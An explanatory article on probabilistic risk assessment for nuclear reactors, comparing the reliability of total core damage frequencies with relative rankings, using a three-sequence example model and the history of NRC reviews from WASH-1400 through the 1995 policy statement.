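# Absolute and relative results in probabilistic risk assessment

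## How a probabilistic risk assessment yields a total and a ranking

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how likely a complex engineered system is to fail badly, and how it would fail. Analysts list the ways an accident could happen, estimate how likely each one is, and combine the estimates. Around 1960, engineers at Boeing and Bell Labs developed one of its main tools, the fault tree, to study the launch systems of nuclear weapons, as Boyer recounts in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (2018), a NASA briefing for the offshore oil industry. Nuclear engineers adopted the method in the 1970s, starting with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and every commercial nuclear plant in the United States now uses it. Some countries and industries call it probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) or quantitative risk assessment (QRA).

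A PRA gives two kinds of result. One is a total, which for a reactor is usually the core damage frequency, the estimated number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year. The other is a relative insight, a finding about which contributors matter more than others or whether a change to the plant raises or lowers the risk.

Practitioners in nuclear power and aerospace have long considered the relative results more trustworthy than the total. Some even call the total meaningless.

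*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) is a question-and-answer guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It quotes the strong version of this view, that "only the insights matter", and calls it limited. Regulators compare totals with numerical guidelines, and an analyst needs numbers for both a pump failure and an earthquake to tell which matters more. The same calculation produces the ranking and the total, so it is not obvious why the ranking should be more reliable.

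### From a disturbance to a sum

Every PRA of a reactor starts from initiating events, which are disturbances to normal operation that the plant must respond to, such as a pipe break, a loss of outside power or an earthquake. Most end harmlessly because some safety system works. An accident sequence is an initiating event followed by the failures that turn it into an accident.

Analysts find the sequences by drawing event trees. The NRC's *Introduction to Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a training text for plant inspectors, gives the example of an instructor who misses the morning class. The initiating event is sunrise. To reach the classroom, the instructor needs an alarm clock or a wake-up call, then a car, then the elevator or the stairs. The tree splits into success and failure branches at each of these, but only where the outcome depends on it. If the alarm clock works, the wake-up call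 is irrelevant, and if the car breaks down, the elevator is irrelevant. Each path through the tree is one sequence. Two paths can both end in an empty classroom and still differ considerably, since the instructor is asleep in one and stuck in traffic in the other. Reactor analysts likewise sort core-damage sequences by how severe the aftermath could be.

A fault tree works backward from a failure to its causes. The analyst takes one failure from the event tree, say "alarm clock fails to operate at sunrise", and looks for everything that could cause it. The buzzer may have no power, get no command to buzz, or be broken. The analyst then looks for the causes of each of these, and continues until the events are simple enough to have failure data. The result is a list of minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults that can make the system fail. A broken buzzer is a minimal cut set by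 itself, but a broken buzzer together with a power cut is not, because the broken buzzer alone is enough to cause the failure.

Analysts multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each further failure in a cut set. They add the cut set frequencies to get the frequency of the sequence, then add the sequence frequencies to get the core damage frequency. A study that stops there is a Level 1 PRA. Level 2 also estimates the release of radioactive material, and Level 3 the resulting harm to health and property. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* says that uncertainty grows at each level and warns that no single number can represent a PRA's results.

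### A reactor with three sequences

The following illustrative model has three sequences, while real PRAs contain thousands. Its inputs are invented, although Siu and colleagues also use 0.05 a year as an example frequency for loss of outside power.

| Sequence | Initiating event, per year | Further failures | Result, per year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Blackout | Loss of outside power, 0.05 | Diesel generator A fails, 0.03; diesel generator B fails, 0.03; power not recovered in time, 0.2 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 64% |
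| 2. Small pipe break | Break, 0.001 | Operator error, 0.004 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 29% |
| 3. Loss of feedwater | Loss of the normal water supply, 0.5 | Backup feedwater fails, 0.0001; last-resort cooling fails, 0.02 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 7% |
| Total | | | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |

The total is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ core-damaging accidents a year. This is an ordinary result. According to the NRC training text, most commercial plants fall between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶. The total corresponds to an average of one accident in about 71,000 years, but nobody expects the reactor to run that long, and Siu and colleagues call the average interval a theoretical concept for frequencies this small. In practice, the figure is used to calculate the chance of an accident over a real period, which is about 1 in 1,800 for forty years of operation.

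The last column is already a ranking, which would be hard to guess from the initiating events alone. In this model, loss of feedwater happens 500 times as often as a small pipe break but contributes a quarter as much, because two dependable systems protect the core after a loss of feedwater, while protection after a pipe break depends entirely on a person taking the right action.

### Two importance measures, two orders

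Plant managers usually want to rank components and human actions, since those are what they can fix. They do this with importance measures, which are numbers used to rank components and actions by their effect on the total risk. Two are common. In the notation used here, *R* is the total risk, *R*₀ is the total recomputed assuming the component never fails, and *R*₁ is the total recomputed assuming it has already failed.

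- Fussell-Vesely importance = (*R* − *R*₀) / *R*. This is the share of total risk that comes from sequences in which the failure takes part.
- Risk achievement worth = *R*₁ / *R*. This is the factor by which total risk rises if the component is out of action.

If diesel generator A never failed, the blackout sequence could not occur and the total would fall from 14 to 5 millionths a year, so the generator's Fussell-Vesely importance is 9/14, or 64%. If the generator had already failed, the blackout sequence would have a frequency of 0.05 × 0.03 × 0.2 = 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year. Adding the other two sequences gives 3.05 × 10⁻⁴ a year, about 22 times the original total.

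For the operator action in the pipe-break sequence, the Fussell-Vesely importance is 4/14, or 29%. If the operator is certain to fail, every small pipe break damages the core, the total rises to 1.01 × 10⁻³ a year, and the risk achievement worth is about 72. The diesel therefore ranks above the operator action on one measure and well below it on the other.

| Failure | Probability | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth |
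|---|---|---|---|
| Either diesel generator | 0.03 | 64% | 22 |
| Power not recovered | 0.2 | 64% | 3.6 |
| Operator error | 0.004 | 29% | 72 |
| Backup feedwater | 0.0001 | 7% | 715 |
| Last-resort cooling | 0.02 | 7% | 4.5 |

(The Fussell-Vesely figures add up to far more than 100%, because one sequence needs several failures and each of them gets credit for the whole of it.)

Backup feedwater is the extreme case, since it appears in the smallest sequence but has by far the largest risk achievement worth. In a model like this one, where each failure enters the sum only by multiplication, risk achievement worth equals 1 + FV × (1 − *p*) / *p*, where FV is the Fussell-Vesely importance and *p* is the failure probability. For a given FV, the second term grows as *p* shrinks. A very reliable component contributes little to the risk because it rarely fails, and for the same reason the risk estimate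 rises sharply if the component stops being reliable.

Both orders are correct. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined achievement worth for deciding which features most need reliability assurance and maintenance. For choosing improvements, they defined risk reduction worth, which is *R* / *R*₀ and always gives the same order as Fussell-Vesely importance. A manager with money for one upgrade should look at the diesels and the recovery of power, while a manager deciding what to inspect most often should start with backup feedwater.

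Any claim that "the ranking" is trustworthy therefore has to specify which ranking. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's standing panel of reactor-safety advisers, made a related complaint in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000). The committee wrote that what counts as important is "somewhat arbitrary". Some applications put a component in the high-significance class if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeded 0.005 and its achievement worth exceeded 2, or if either the first measure exceeded 0.1 or the second exceeded 100. Other applications used different cut-offs, and nobody knew how any of these choices related to core damage frequency. The committee also pointed out that components that look unimportant individually can matter as a group.

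### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

PRA analysts separate chance from ignorance. Whether a given diesel starts tonight is a matter of chance, which the probabilities in the model describe. How often such diesels fail in the long run is a fact the analyst may not know well. In *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) divide the second kind of uncertainty into three types.

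Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the input numbers. Failures are rare, so the data are thin. Analysts therefore give each input a probability distribution instead of a single value and carry the distributions through the calculation. This can go wrong when one set of data supplies two inputs, as it would for a pair of identical diesels. Suppose the analysts think diesels of this make are equally likely to fail 1% or 5% of the time. The average is still 0.03. But the two machines are either both good or both bad, so the average chance that both fail is (0.01² + 0.05²) / 2 = 0.0013, not the 0.0009 used in the table above. The result for the blackout sequence rises from 9 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, although the average failure probability of each diesel is unchanged.

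When the inputs are probability distributions, the total is one too, so quoting a single figure means choosing one value from that distribution. Siu and colleagues give the example of a plant whose core damage frequency has a 5% chance of being below 10⁻⁶ a year and a 5% chance of being above 10⁻⁴. If the distribution is lognormal, as is usual for such quantities, the most likely value is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, the median is 10⁻⁵ and the mean is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. The highest is almost twenty times the lowest, although all three describe the same state of knowledge. The NRC compares the mean with its guidelines.

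They also observe that the frequency of a single contributor can be uncertain by several powers of ten, while the sum of all the contributors has a much narrower relative spread. This conflicts with the practitioners' view because, as far as parameter uncertainty goes, an analyst may know the total better than the items being ranked, at least where the errors in different sequences are unrelated.

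Model uncertainty is doubt about the form of the model, which arises when experts don't agree on how to represent something. In the three-sequence model, one working diesel is assumed to be enough to cool the core during the blackout sequence. If the plant needed both, the sequence's frequency would be about 66 times higher.

Common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent components fail for one shared reason such as bad maintenance, is a constant source of this kind of doubt. Boyer works through a pair of valves that each fail with probability 0.001. If they are independent, both fail once in a million demands. If 4.7% of valve failures have a cause that also disables the other valve, the probability that both fail is 4.8 × 10⁻⁵, 48 times higher. Adding a third valve lowers the probability of total failure only to 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, assuming a shared cause always disables all three.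 A rival method, which allows for causes that disable only some of the valves, gives 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. The three-sequence model leaves out common causes and treats its diesels as independent.

Completeness uncertainty is doubt about what the model omits. Some omissions are deliberate. For example, an operator may have no earthquake study, or may not have modelled accidents during shutdown. Drouin and colleagues mention ageing and organisational factors as effects that PRAs typically do not address. Analysts can often put an upper bound on the risk from a gap they know about. Failure modes that nobody has thought of cannot be analysed, so the NRC relies on safety margins, several independent layers of protection and monitoring. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards judges that gaps in the treatment of fires, shutdown or human performance will also distort the importance measures used for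 ranking.

### Four uses of a PRA

People who say that PRA works, or that it does not, may have different uses in mind. PRA has at least four uses, and evidence that it works for one does not necessarily apply to the others.

**Finding unknown weak points.** Engineers give PRA much of its credit for revealing problems they hadn't anticipated. Early studies showed that a small pipe break could matter more than the large one designers had planned for, and drew attention to human error and common-cause failure. Later studies showed the danger of a complete blackout, and the NRC issued a rule on it in 1988. Siu and colleagues also describe a French study which found that a reactor in shutdown could, under some conditions, be about as likely to suffer core damage as one at full power. Carefully drawing the trees contributes a lot to such discoveries, but engineers need at least rough numbers to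 see that a small break matters more than a large one. However, Youngblood, Dezfuli and Siu, in *PRA In Design*, report from a 2009 workshop of NASA and NRC practitioners that some design-stage PRAs had missed flaws which other processes caught. Boyer considers the traditional methods good at tracing how component failures combine, but typically ineffective when problems come from complex interactions that no engineer intended.

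**Ranking known contributors.** Here the analyst already has a list of contributors to the risk and wants to rank them. Boyer presents results for a crewed spacecraft in which debris striking the vehicle in orbit ranks first, with 30% of the total risk and a probability of 1 in 300. The workshop participants valued PRA for putting very different hazards on a "level playing field".

To compare two designs, the analyst runs the model once for each and takes the difference between the results. In the three-sequence reactor, halving the chance that power stays off would cut the total by 32%, and halving the operator's error rate would cut it by 14%. The NRC training text calls such a result a relative measure and gives an example. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the owner of the Big Rock Point plant in Michigan used a PRA to argue that seven of the changes then under discussion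 would barely lower the risk there. The company won exemptions and saved more than $45 million.

**Stating the total** is the only one of the four uses that needs the bottom-line number itself to be right, for instance when a regulator wants to know whether a plant's risk is below a limit. How much the total matters depends on the decision. A risk-informed decision considers the PRA alongside engineering rules and safety margins, while a risk-based decision relies on the PRA alone. The NRC's stated policy is to make only risk-informed decisions. The total is also the hardest result to check. Youngblood and colleagues call it impractical to validate predictions of very low event frequencies against experience. Engineers could test intermediate results, such as how often particular combinations of failures occur, but Youngblood and colleagues think they seldom do.

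## What official reviews and practitioners concluded

The NRC and its advisers developed the preference for rankings over totals in a series of documents written between 1978 and 1995. These documents are expert testimony. The experts had read the models closely and knew where the analysts had good data and where they had guessed, so the documents are strong evidence on those points. They are weaker evidence that a PRA's ranking is correct, because none of the experts had a true ranking to check the computed one against, any more than they had a true core damage frequency. Their trust in the ranking was a judgement, so it is fair to ask what reasons they gave for it.

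### The 1975 study and its Executive Summary

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400 after its report number, was the first large PRA in the United States. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it. Sixty people worked on it over three years, at a cost of about four million dollars. They estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the hundred reactors expected in the country by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

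Far more people read the Executive Summary than the study itself, and the summary went well beyond this figure. The analysts had estimated deaths by combining possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data, and the summary compared the results with other dangers.

| Event in the United States | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Air crash | 1 in 2 years | 1 in 2,000 years |
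| Fire | 1 in 7 years | 1 in 200 years |
| Explosion | 1 in 16 years | 1 in 120 years |
| Toxic gas | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 1,000 years |
| Earthquake | 1 in 20 years | 1 in 50 years |
| Meteorite | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
| 100 reactors | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |

The comparison with meteorites became famous. The summary put the uncertainty in the reactor probabilities at a factor of five in either direction. It counted only early deaths in these comparisons and reported cancers separately. For example, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would cause about 170 extra cancers a year, most of them within a few decades. The summary also said the team was unlikely to have overlooked any accident that would significantly change the overall risk.

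The table compares reactors with dangers outside the model, so it depends on the reactor total and isn't a relative insight in the sense used here. The gaps are so wide that if the reactor figures were a hundred times too low, reactors would still rank below every other danger in the table except meteorites. But the claim that reactors were no more dangerous than meteorites would be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

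### The Lewis review of 1978

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw nuclear policy, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, particularly its Executive Summary. In July 1977 the agency appointed a seven-member review group led by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California at Santa Barbara. The group included past critics and defenders of the study, as well as people who had taken no part in the dispute.

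Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) spent a year reviewing the Reactor Safety Study for their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. They found nothing wrong with event trees and fault trees as such, which they regarded as simply a way of applying logic. They could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain that its error bands were too narrow, but couldn't say by how much.

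The group could not say whether the total was too high or too low because it had found errors in both directions. The study made little allowance for operators improvising during an accident, and regulators' habits of caution had influenced the choice of uncertain inputs. Both would make the total too high. Its weak treatment of common-cause failure would make the total too low, and so would any accidents it had missed. The group could not weigh these errors against each other. It also found thin data and, in places, incorrect statistical methods. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a January 1979 television discussion on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis replied "That's exactly right" when an interviewer asked whether the findings might be right with no way of measuring whether they were.

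Lewis and colleagues judged the study's relative results much more favorably. They listed identifying the relative importance of different classes of accident among its achievements, and complained that the NRC was making too little use of these results. The study had shown that small pipe breaks, human error and transients (disturbances that require the reactor to shut down) contributed heavily to the risk, but the agency's research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect this. The group could also point to a practical success. The study had found that a check valve problem was the largest contributor to core melt in one of the two reactor types, and by 1978 the problem had been dealt with at the affected reactors.

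However, the same reviewers did not accept part of the ranking. Lewis and colleagues wrote that they were "unconvinced" by the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed negligibly to the risk.

They had in mind a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, seven months before the final version of the study came out. The fire disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Five and a half hours in, the operators had lost control of all eleven pressure relief valves, and their only source of cooling water was a pump meant for another purpose. They repaired the valves in time. A reader of the study would not have identified fire as an important way for an accident to begin.

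The study's analysts added an appendix on Browns Ferry, which put the chance that the fire would cause a core melt at 1 in 300. The group's criticism of this calculation illustrates model uncertainty. Four of the relief valves had worked for five and a half hours before failing. To estimate the chance of an earlier failure, the analysts assumed that the valves failed at random, after an average of five and a half hours, and got 63%. But the valves ran on compressed air and had stopped when their shared tank was empty. The group pointed out that the same reasoning would give a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

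Lewis and colleagues accepted absolute probabilities for individual subsystems where data were adequate and analysts could quantify the uncertainty. They thought the method could still reveal how accidents might unfold when data were poor, but they advised against any pressure to put numbers on what nobody could quantify. They did not argue that relative results are more accurate in general, and the later slogan that "only the insights matter" leaves out their distinction between adequate and poor data.

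One member, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, wanted to go further. In a footnote to the summary, he doubted that any PRA could give high confidence that the chance of a core melt was "well below the limit set by experience". He objected only to this total frequency. Large commercial reactors had by then run for about 300 reactor-years without a melt. By the usual statistical rule, that record gives 95% confidence that the frequency was below about 1 in 100 per year. The study's figure was 200 times lower, and that difference depended entirely on the model.

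The nuclear industry thought the group had been too agnostic. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) argued that the study's results could be too optimistic by a factor of less than 4, but that its mean was more probably too pessimistic by a factor of 12. Applied to the published estimate of 1 in 20,000, these factors give about 1 in 5,000 at worst and 1 in 240,000 as the most likely value. EPRI agreed with the group that the error bands were too small, and put the factor at 13. Critics and defenders of the study therefore agreed that it was overconfident, but disagreed about whether its total was too high or too low.

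### What the NRC allowed and barred in January 1979

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the review's findings. In a statement that the agency's chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the commissioners withdrew any past endorsement of the Executive Summary and said they did not regard the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. In 1975, by contrast, the agency's press release had called the study "a soundly based and impressive work".

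Instructions sent to the staff the same day are the closest thing in this history to a formal rule on absolute and relative results.

| Material | Allowed | Barred |
|---|---|---|
| PRA techniques in general | Estimating the relative importance of accident sequences, if the cases are similar enough for the comparison to survive thin data | Estimating absolute failure probabilities for subsystems, unless there are adequate data and either a quantified uncertainty or a deliberately cautious analysis |
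| The study's event probabilities | Comparing alternative designs or requirements, with explicit attention to the review group's criticisms | Use as the principal basis for any regulatory decision |
| The study's overall risk results | Comparing nuclear power with other risks, with a warning about the wide uncertainty | The same comparison without the warning |
| The study's model of harm to the public | Relative comparisons, as secondary evidence and with attention to the criticisms | Licensing decisions about particular sites, until analysts had refined and tested the model |

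The warning in the third row had to mention how hard it is to be highly confident in estimates far below what experience supports. Von Hippel had made this point in a footnote, and now the whole staff was instructed to make it.

The instructions permitted relative use only under stated conditions. The first condition is the most important because it requires the items in a ranking to be similar. It allows a comparison of two pumps with similar service records, but not of a pump with an earthquake.

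In the television discussion five days later, John Taylor, who ran the reactor division at Westinghouse, welcomed the review as advice to use PRA "more on a relative assessment basis" when setting priorities for safety work. He also suggested using it to compare nuclear power with other sources of energy, which would require estimating the total risk of each source. Henry Kendall, a physicist and a founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, took the review to mean that nobody could rule out that reactors were unsafe, though he added that they might not be.

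Neither man defended the total. Taylor explained that the industry relied on engineering standards and backup systems, and had not relaxed them because of the study's low figures. Westinghouse therefore lost little by giving up the total, and the industry had no strong reason to resist a view that gave it less weight. This may explain some of the broad agreement on that view.

### The 1984 reference document

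The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months after the NRC's statement. Both of the main investigations recommended wider use of PRA, and the agency and the industry produced many more studies over the next few years. The NRC reviewed them in its *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Reference Document* (NUREG-1050) of September 1984, which contains the clearest official statement of the practitioners' view. The document concluded that regulators could make good use of PRA as long as they trusted its "qualitative and relative insights" more than the precise size of the numbers.

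Unlike the Lewis group, the writers gave a reason. The most common accident sequences consist of failures that happen fairly often at plants, so there are data on them, and discovering a rare and unusual failure would probably not change which sequences dominate. The writers had a high degree of confidence in the qualitative findings about accidents that start inside the plant, but only "a fair degree" of confidence in those about earthquakes, fires and floods.

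This argument is reasonable for the part of the ranking that covers sequences starting with frequent events, such as a loss of outside power. It doesn't help with events rarer than about once in 1,000 reactor-years, for which the writers described the data as poor and unlikely to improve soon. They put the uncertainty in core-melt frequency at up to a factor of 10 either way for accidents that start inside the plant, and at a factor of 10 to 30 for those that start outside. They also admitted that issues sometimes surface that neither PRA nor traditional analysis had considered important. Their example was pressurised thermal shock, in which cold water reaches a hot reactor vessel that is still under pressure and may crack it.

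The document also shows how well the 1975 ranking had held up after nine years. Small pipe breaks and transients still usually dominated, and large pipe breaks usually did not. However, earthquakes, fires and floods now seemed to play an important role, although the 1975 study had dismissed them, a judgment the Lewis group had doubted. The document describes this conclusion as tentative and says it varied greatly between plants. Published estimates of core-melt frequency for different American plants ranged from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ a year, and the 1975 total of 5 × 10⁻⁵ lay within that range. On this evidence, the total had held up no worse than the ranking, but later PRAs are only a weak check on an earlier one because they share many of its methods.

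A better check would use operating experience. The NRC had begun to study precursors, which are real incidents that could have led to core damage. NRC staff reported that the first results agreed fairly well with PRAs, to within a factor of ten, on the likelihood of a core melt and on the main contributors. If that is right, the results support the PRAs' estimates of the total likelihood as well as their ranking of contributors.

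### The Advisory Committee's letter of July 1991

In July 1991 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote to the NRC's chairman because it was unhappy with how the agency's staff handled PRA results. *First Report of the NRC PRA External Review Group* (Weeks, 1993) reprints the letter. Staff members were quoting core damage probabilities to three significant figures and seemed to believe them. The committee wrote that in most PRAs "even the first significant figure" was too inaccurate to play an important role in a regulatory decision. By that standard, the 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ computed earlier for the three-sequence reactor should read "somewhere around 10⁻⁵".

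The committee added that people had widely recognised since WASH-1400 that bottom-line probabilities are "among the weakest results of a PRA", with the greatest uncertainties. It offered no argument for this claim, which covered the probability of core melt as well as those of immediate and delayed deaths. The claim is easy to believe for deaths, because an estimate of deaths carries the errors of all three levels of a PRA. It is harder to accept for core melt, because, as Siu and colleagues point out, the frequency of a single contributor can be far more uncertain, in relative terms, than the sum of all contributors.

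In the letter, the committee said that bottom-line figures were not useless, and that the uncertainty in them was as important a number as the probability itself. It objected to staff who compared a total with a threshold, gave the usual warning about uncertainty and then ignored it. It recommended that the agency decide in advance how confident it needed to be that a plant was on the right side of the threshold, taking into account the consequences of being wrong in either direction.

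The letter also complained that analysts at the NRC often built pessimistic assumptions into a PRA, and that officials then added a further safety margin when they used it. The committee wanted realistic PRAs, with caution added only when making decisions, because it was worried about self-deception and wasted resources. Uneven pessimism can also change how contributors to risk are ranked, by making those the analysts treated most cautiously look more important than they are.

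Harold Lewis was a member of the committee by this time, and the circle of experts was small. Robert Budnitz, who had served on the 1978 review, helped write the 1984 reference document, as did William Vesely, co-author of the standard work on importance measures. Herbert Kouts sat on the 1978 review, chaired a panel that reviewed the 1984 document in draft, and joined the outside group that advised the NRC after the 1991 letter. These people were well qualified, and the overlap was not improper. But when a later document repeats an earlier conclusion, the same people are often repeating themselves, so there are fewer independent opinions than documents.

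That outside group also included John Garrick, whose firm performed PRAs for the industry. In the comments that Weeks collected, Garrick used "bottom line" differently, to mean a set of accident scenarios that engineers can rank and break down to see where a plant is vulnerable and what could be done about it. He thought the NRC's draft guidance had far too much about statistics and too little about how plants work. In his view, an analyst who could walk through an accident and explain the plant's response at each step was much more of a PRA expert than one who merely knew what a minimal cut set was. If he is right, a ranking is only as trustworthy as the analyst's understanding of the plant, which a reader can't judge from the printed list of importance measures alone.

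In 1994, an NRC working group gave the staff's formal answer in *A Review of NRC Staff Uses of Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. The review recommended more guidance, training and specialists. It also warned against multiplying each accident's frequency by its consequence and adding the results to get one figure for risk. An accident that kills one person every year and an accident that kills a thousand people every thousand years give the same figure, though few people would regard them as the same risk.

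### The 1995 policy statement

The NRC's general policy followed in August 1995 with *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities*, which called for more use of PRA "in all regulatory matters", as far as methods and data allowed. PRA was to complement the existing engineering rules and support defence in depth, the principle that safety should never depend on a single barrier. PRAs used in regulatory decisions were to be as realistic as practicable, with their data open to public review.

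Unlike the position taken in 1979, the policy has no rule that prefers relative results to absolute ones. It refers to "valuable insights, perspective, and general conclusions", but the staff are also to use the agency's numerical safety goals, with due regard for uncertainty, when deciding whether plants in general need new requirements, and that use depends on totals. Protection against a bad number now came from the other rules and safety margins that applied to the decision.

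By then, the operators of nearly every American plant had examined it for weaknesses, usually with a PRA, but the commissioners judged that these examinations did not provide a complete basis for risk-based decisions. They also argued that uncertainty comes from the limits of knowledge and that PRA merely exposes it. Traditional rules contain the same uncertainty, hidden in safety margins that the people who wrote the rules hoped were large enough.

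NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) notes that the agency had not revised this policy in eleven years. It also describes core damage frequency as a key measure for comparing reactors, and mentions the models' limits only in a footnote. Evidently, not everyone distrusted the total, even within the NRC. Ten years later, Siu and colleagues still had to explain to others at the agency why "only the insights matter" goes too far.

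### Apostolakis's defence of the method

The best-known reply to PRA's critics is *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003) by George Apostolakis, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a member of the Advisory Committee. He rejected the charge that analysts care only about bottom-line numbers, saying that none of the many analysts he knew behaved that way. Experienced analysts, he wrote, look at the uncertainties and the dominant scenarios, and they become more suspicious the lower the reported probability is. In his view, engineers perform these studies to understand how a system can fail and to prioritize the failure modes.

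He argues mainly that responsible organisations never base decisions on PRA results alone. Their decisions are risk-informed, and the traditional safety requirements stay largely in place, so a wrong total does limited damage. This is a good defence of how regulators use PRA, but it would apply equally well to a wrong ranking, and it gives no reason to think that the ranking is more accurate than the total.

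He took the other common objections in turn. Some critics say that PRA is pointless when the results are very uncertain. Apostolakis replied that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone performs a PRA, and that a decision-maker is better off seeing it. Others say that nobody can realistically calculate the probabilities of such rare events. He agreed that analysts rely heavily on expert judgement, which is why he insisted on independent peer review before anyone uses the results. (To a newspaper's complaint that PRAs leave out "one technician's unbelievable stupidity", he answered that they leave out acts of unbelievable intelligence too, and that operating experience shows plenty of those.)

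Apostolakis was also open about what the models handle badly or omit:

- mistakes by operators during an accident, especially actions that make it worse
- failures of digital software
- a poor safety culture
- errors in design and manufacture.

He presented these as limitations of PRA in general, but they matter especially for rankings, because a cause missing from the model cannot appear in the list of contributors, however important it is.

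This gap matters more when a PRA is used to relax safety requirements than when it is used to find problems to fix. Apostolakis described how an industry typically comes to accept PRA. Engineers are sceptical at first, then start using it to fix failure modes they hadn't known about, and much later use it to relax requirements that seem to contribute little to safety. American nuclear regulation took about a quarter of a century to reach this last stage, which he dated to 1998. The caution makes sense because a plant that trusts an exaggerated problem spends money on an unnecessary repair, whereas a plant that relaxes a requirement because the model omitted the accidents that requirement prevents becomes more dangerous. Ranking an item as unimportant therefore needs stronger evidence than ranking it as important. The Advisory Committee had noticed the same pattern in 1991, when staff working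 on licence renewal would let a PRA add items to the list for review but never remove any. The committee called this practice "a one-way sieve" and disliked its inconsistency with other NRC rules.

Most of his examples of success are of the bad-news kind. Analysts studied the chemical weapons incinerator at Tooele, Utah, while it was still under construction. They found that the risk to workers was dominated by one scenario, in which vapour from the chemical agent built up in an airlock that fed a furnace and then caught fire. The builders added a vent, and the operators limited how long anything could stay in the airlock. These changes did not require an accurate estimate of the total risk, because the scenario posed a much greater risk than the others and the repair made engineering sense once someone had pointed out the problem.

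But Apostolakis's first example of what PRA taught the nuclear industry is a total, the overall frequency of severe core damage. Before 1975, he wrote, safety experts believed that such damage was extremely unlikely and would always be catastrophic. The Reactor Safety Study put the frequency at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year, much higher than they had expected, and found that the consequences would often be less than catastrophic. Although the estimate was uncertain by at least a factor of ten, it changed the experts' minds.

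## When errors cancel in a ranking and when they do not

The official reviews gave few reasons for trusting a PRA's ranking more than its total. The usual technical reason is that errors cancel. If analysts overestimate every contributor's risk by a factor of ten, the total is ten times too high, but each contributor's share is still right. El-Shanawany (2014), in *Understanding Relative Risk*, a paper about maintenance at nuclear sites, shares the practitioners' view but shows that a common habit among analysts distorts the comparisons that view relies on.

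### Errors that every sequence shares

Let *f*₁, *f*₂, … *f*ₙ be the estimated frequencies of the accident sequences. The estimated share of sequence *i* in the total frequency is *f*ᵢ / (*f*₁ + … + *f*ₙ). If every true frequency is *k* times its estimate, the true share is *kf*ᵢ / (*kf*₁ + … + *kf*ₙ). The *k* cancels, so the estimated share is correct whether *k* is 3 or 3,000.

The argument is exact if *k* is the same for every sequence, and some mistakes meet this condition. Each sequence starts with one initiating event, so if all the initiating frequencies are too low by a factor of three, every sequence's frequency is too low by the same factor. An analyst could cause this by dividing the number of past disturbances by too many reactor-years. In the three-sequence reactor introduced earlier, tripling the initiating frequencies triples the total and leaves the shares at 64%, 29% and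 7%.

Errors in failure probabilities may not cancel, even when they are all wrong by the same factor, because sequences contain different numbers of failures. Suppose the equipment and the operator are all twice as likely to fail as the analysts thought, while the chance of not recovering outside power stays at 0.2. A blackout requires two diesels to fail, and loss of feedwater requires two systems to fail, so the frequency of each rises fourfold. The small pipe break requires only one operator error, so its frequency doubles.

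The table gives the results of these two changes and three others.

| Change to the model | Total, per year | Blackout | Small pipe break | Loss of feedwater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 64% | 29% | 7% |
| All initiating frequencies tripled | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 64% | 29% | 7% |
| All equipment and operator failure probabilities doubled | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 75% | 17% | 8% |
| Common-cause diesel failure added | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 83% | 14% | 3% |
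| Operator error ten times as likely | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 18% | 80% | 2% |
| Earthquake sequence added (87.7% of the total) | 1.14 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.9% | 3.5% | 0.9% |

Doubling all the failure probabilities affects the ranking much less than it affects the total. The original total is too low by a factor of 3.4, but the order stays the same and no share moves by more than 12 percentage points.

When only the operator figure is wrong, the total is too low by about the same factor, 3.6, but the order changes and the pipe break's share of the risk rises from 29% to 80%. An engineer who knew only that the total was three and a half times too low would therefore not know whether to trust the ranking. An error much smaller than tenfold would also change the order, because the pipe break overtakes the blackout once the probability of operator error exceeds 0.009, a little more than twice the estimate.

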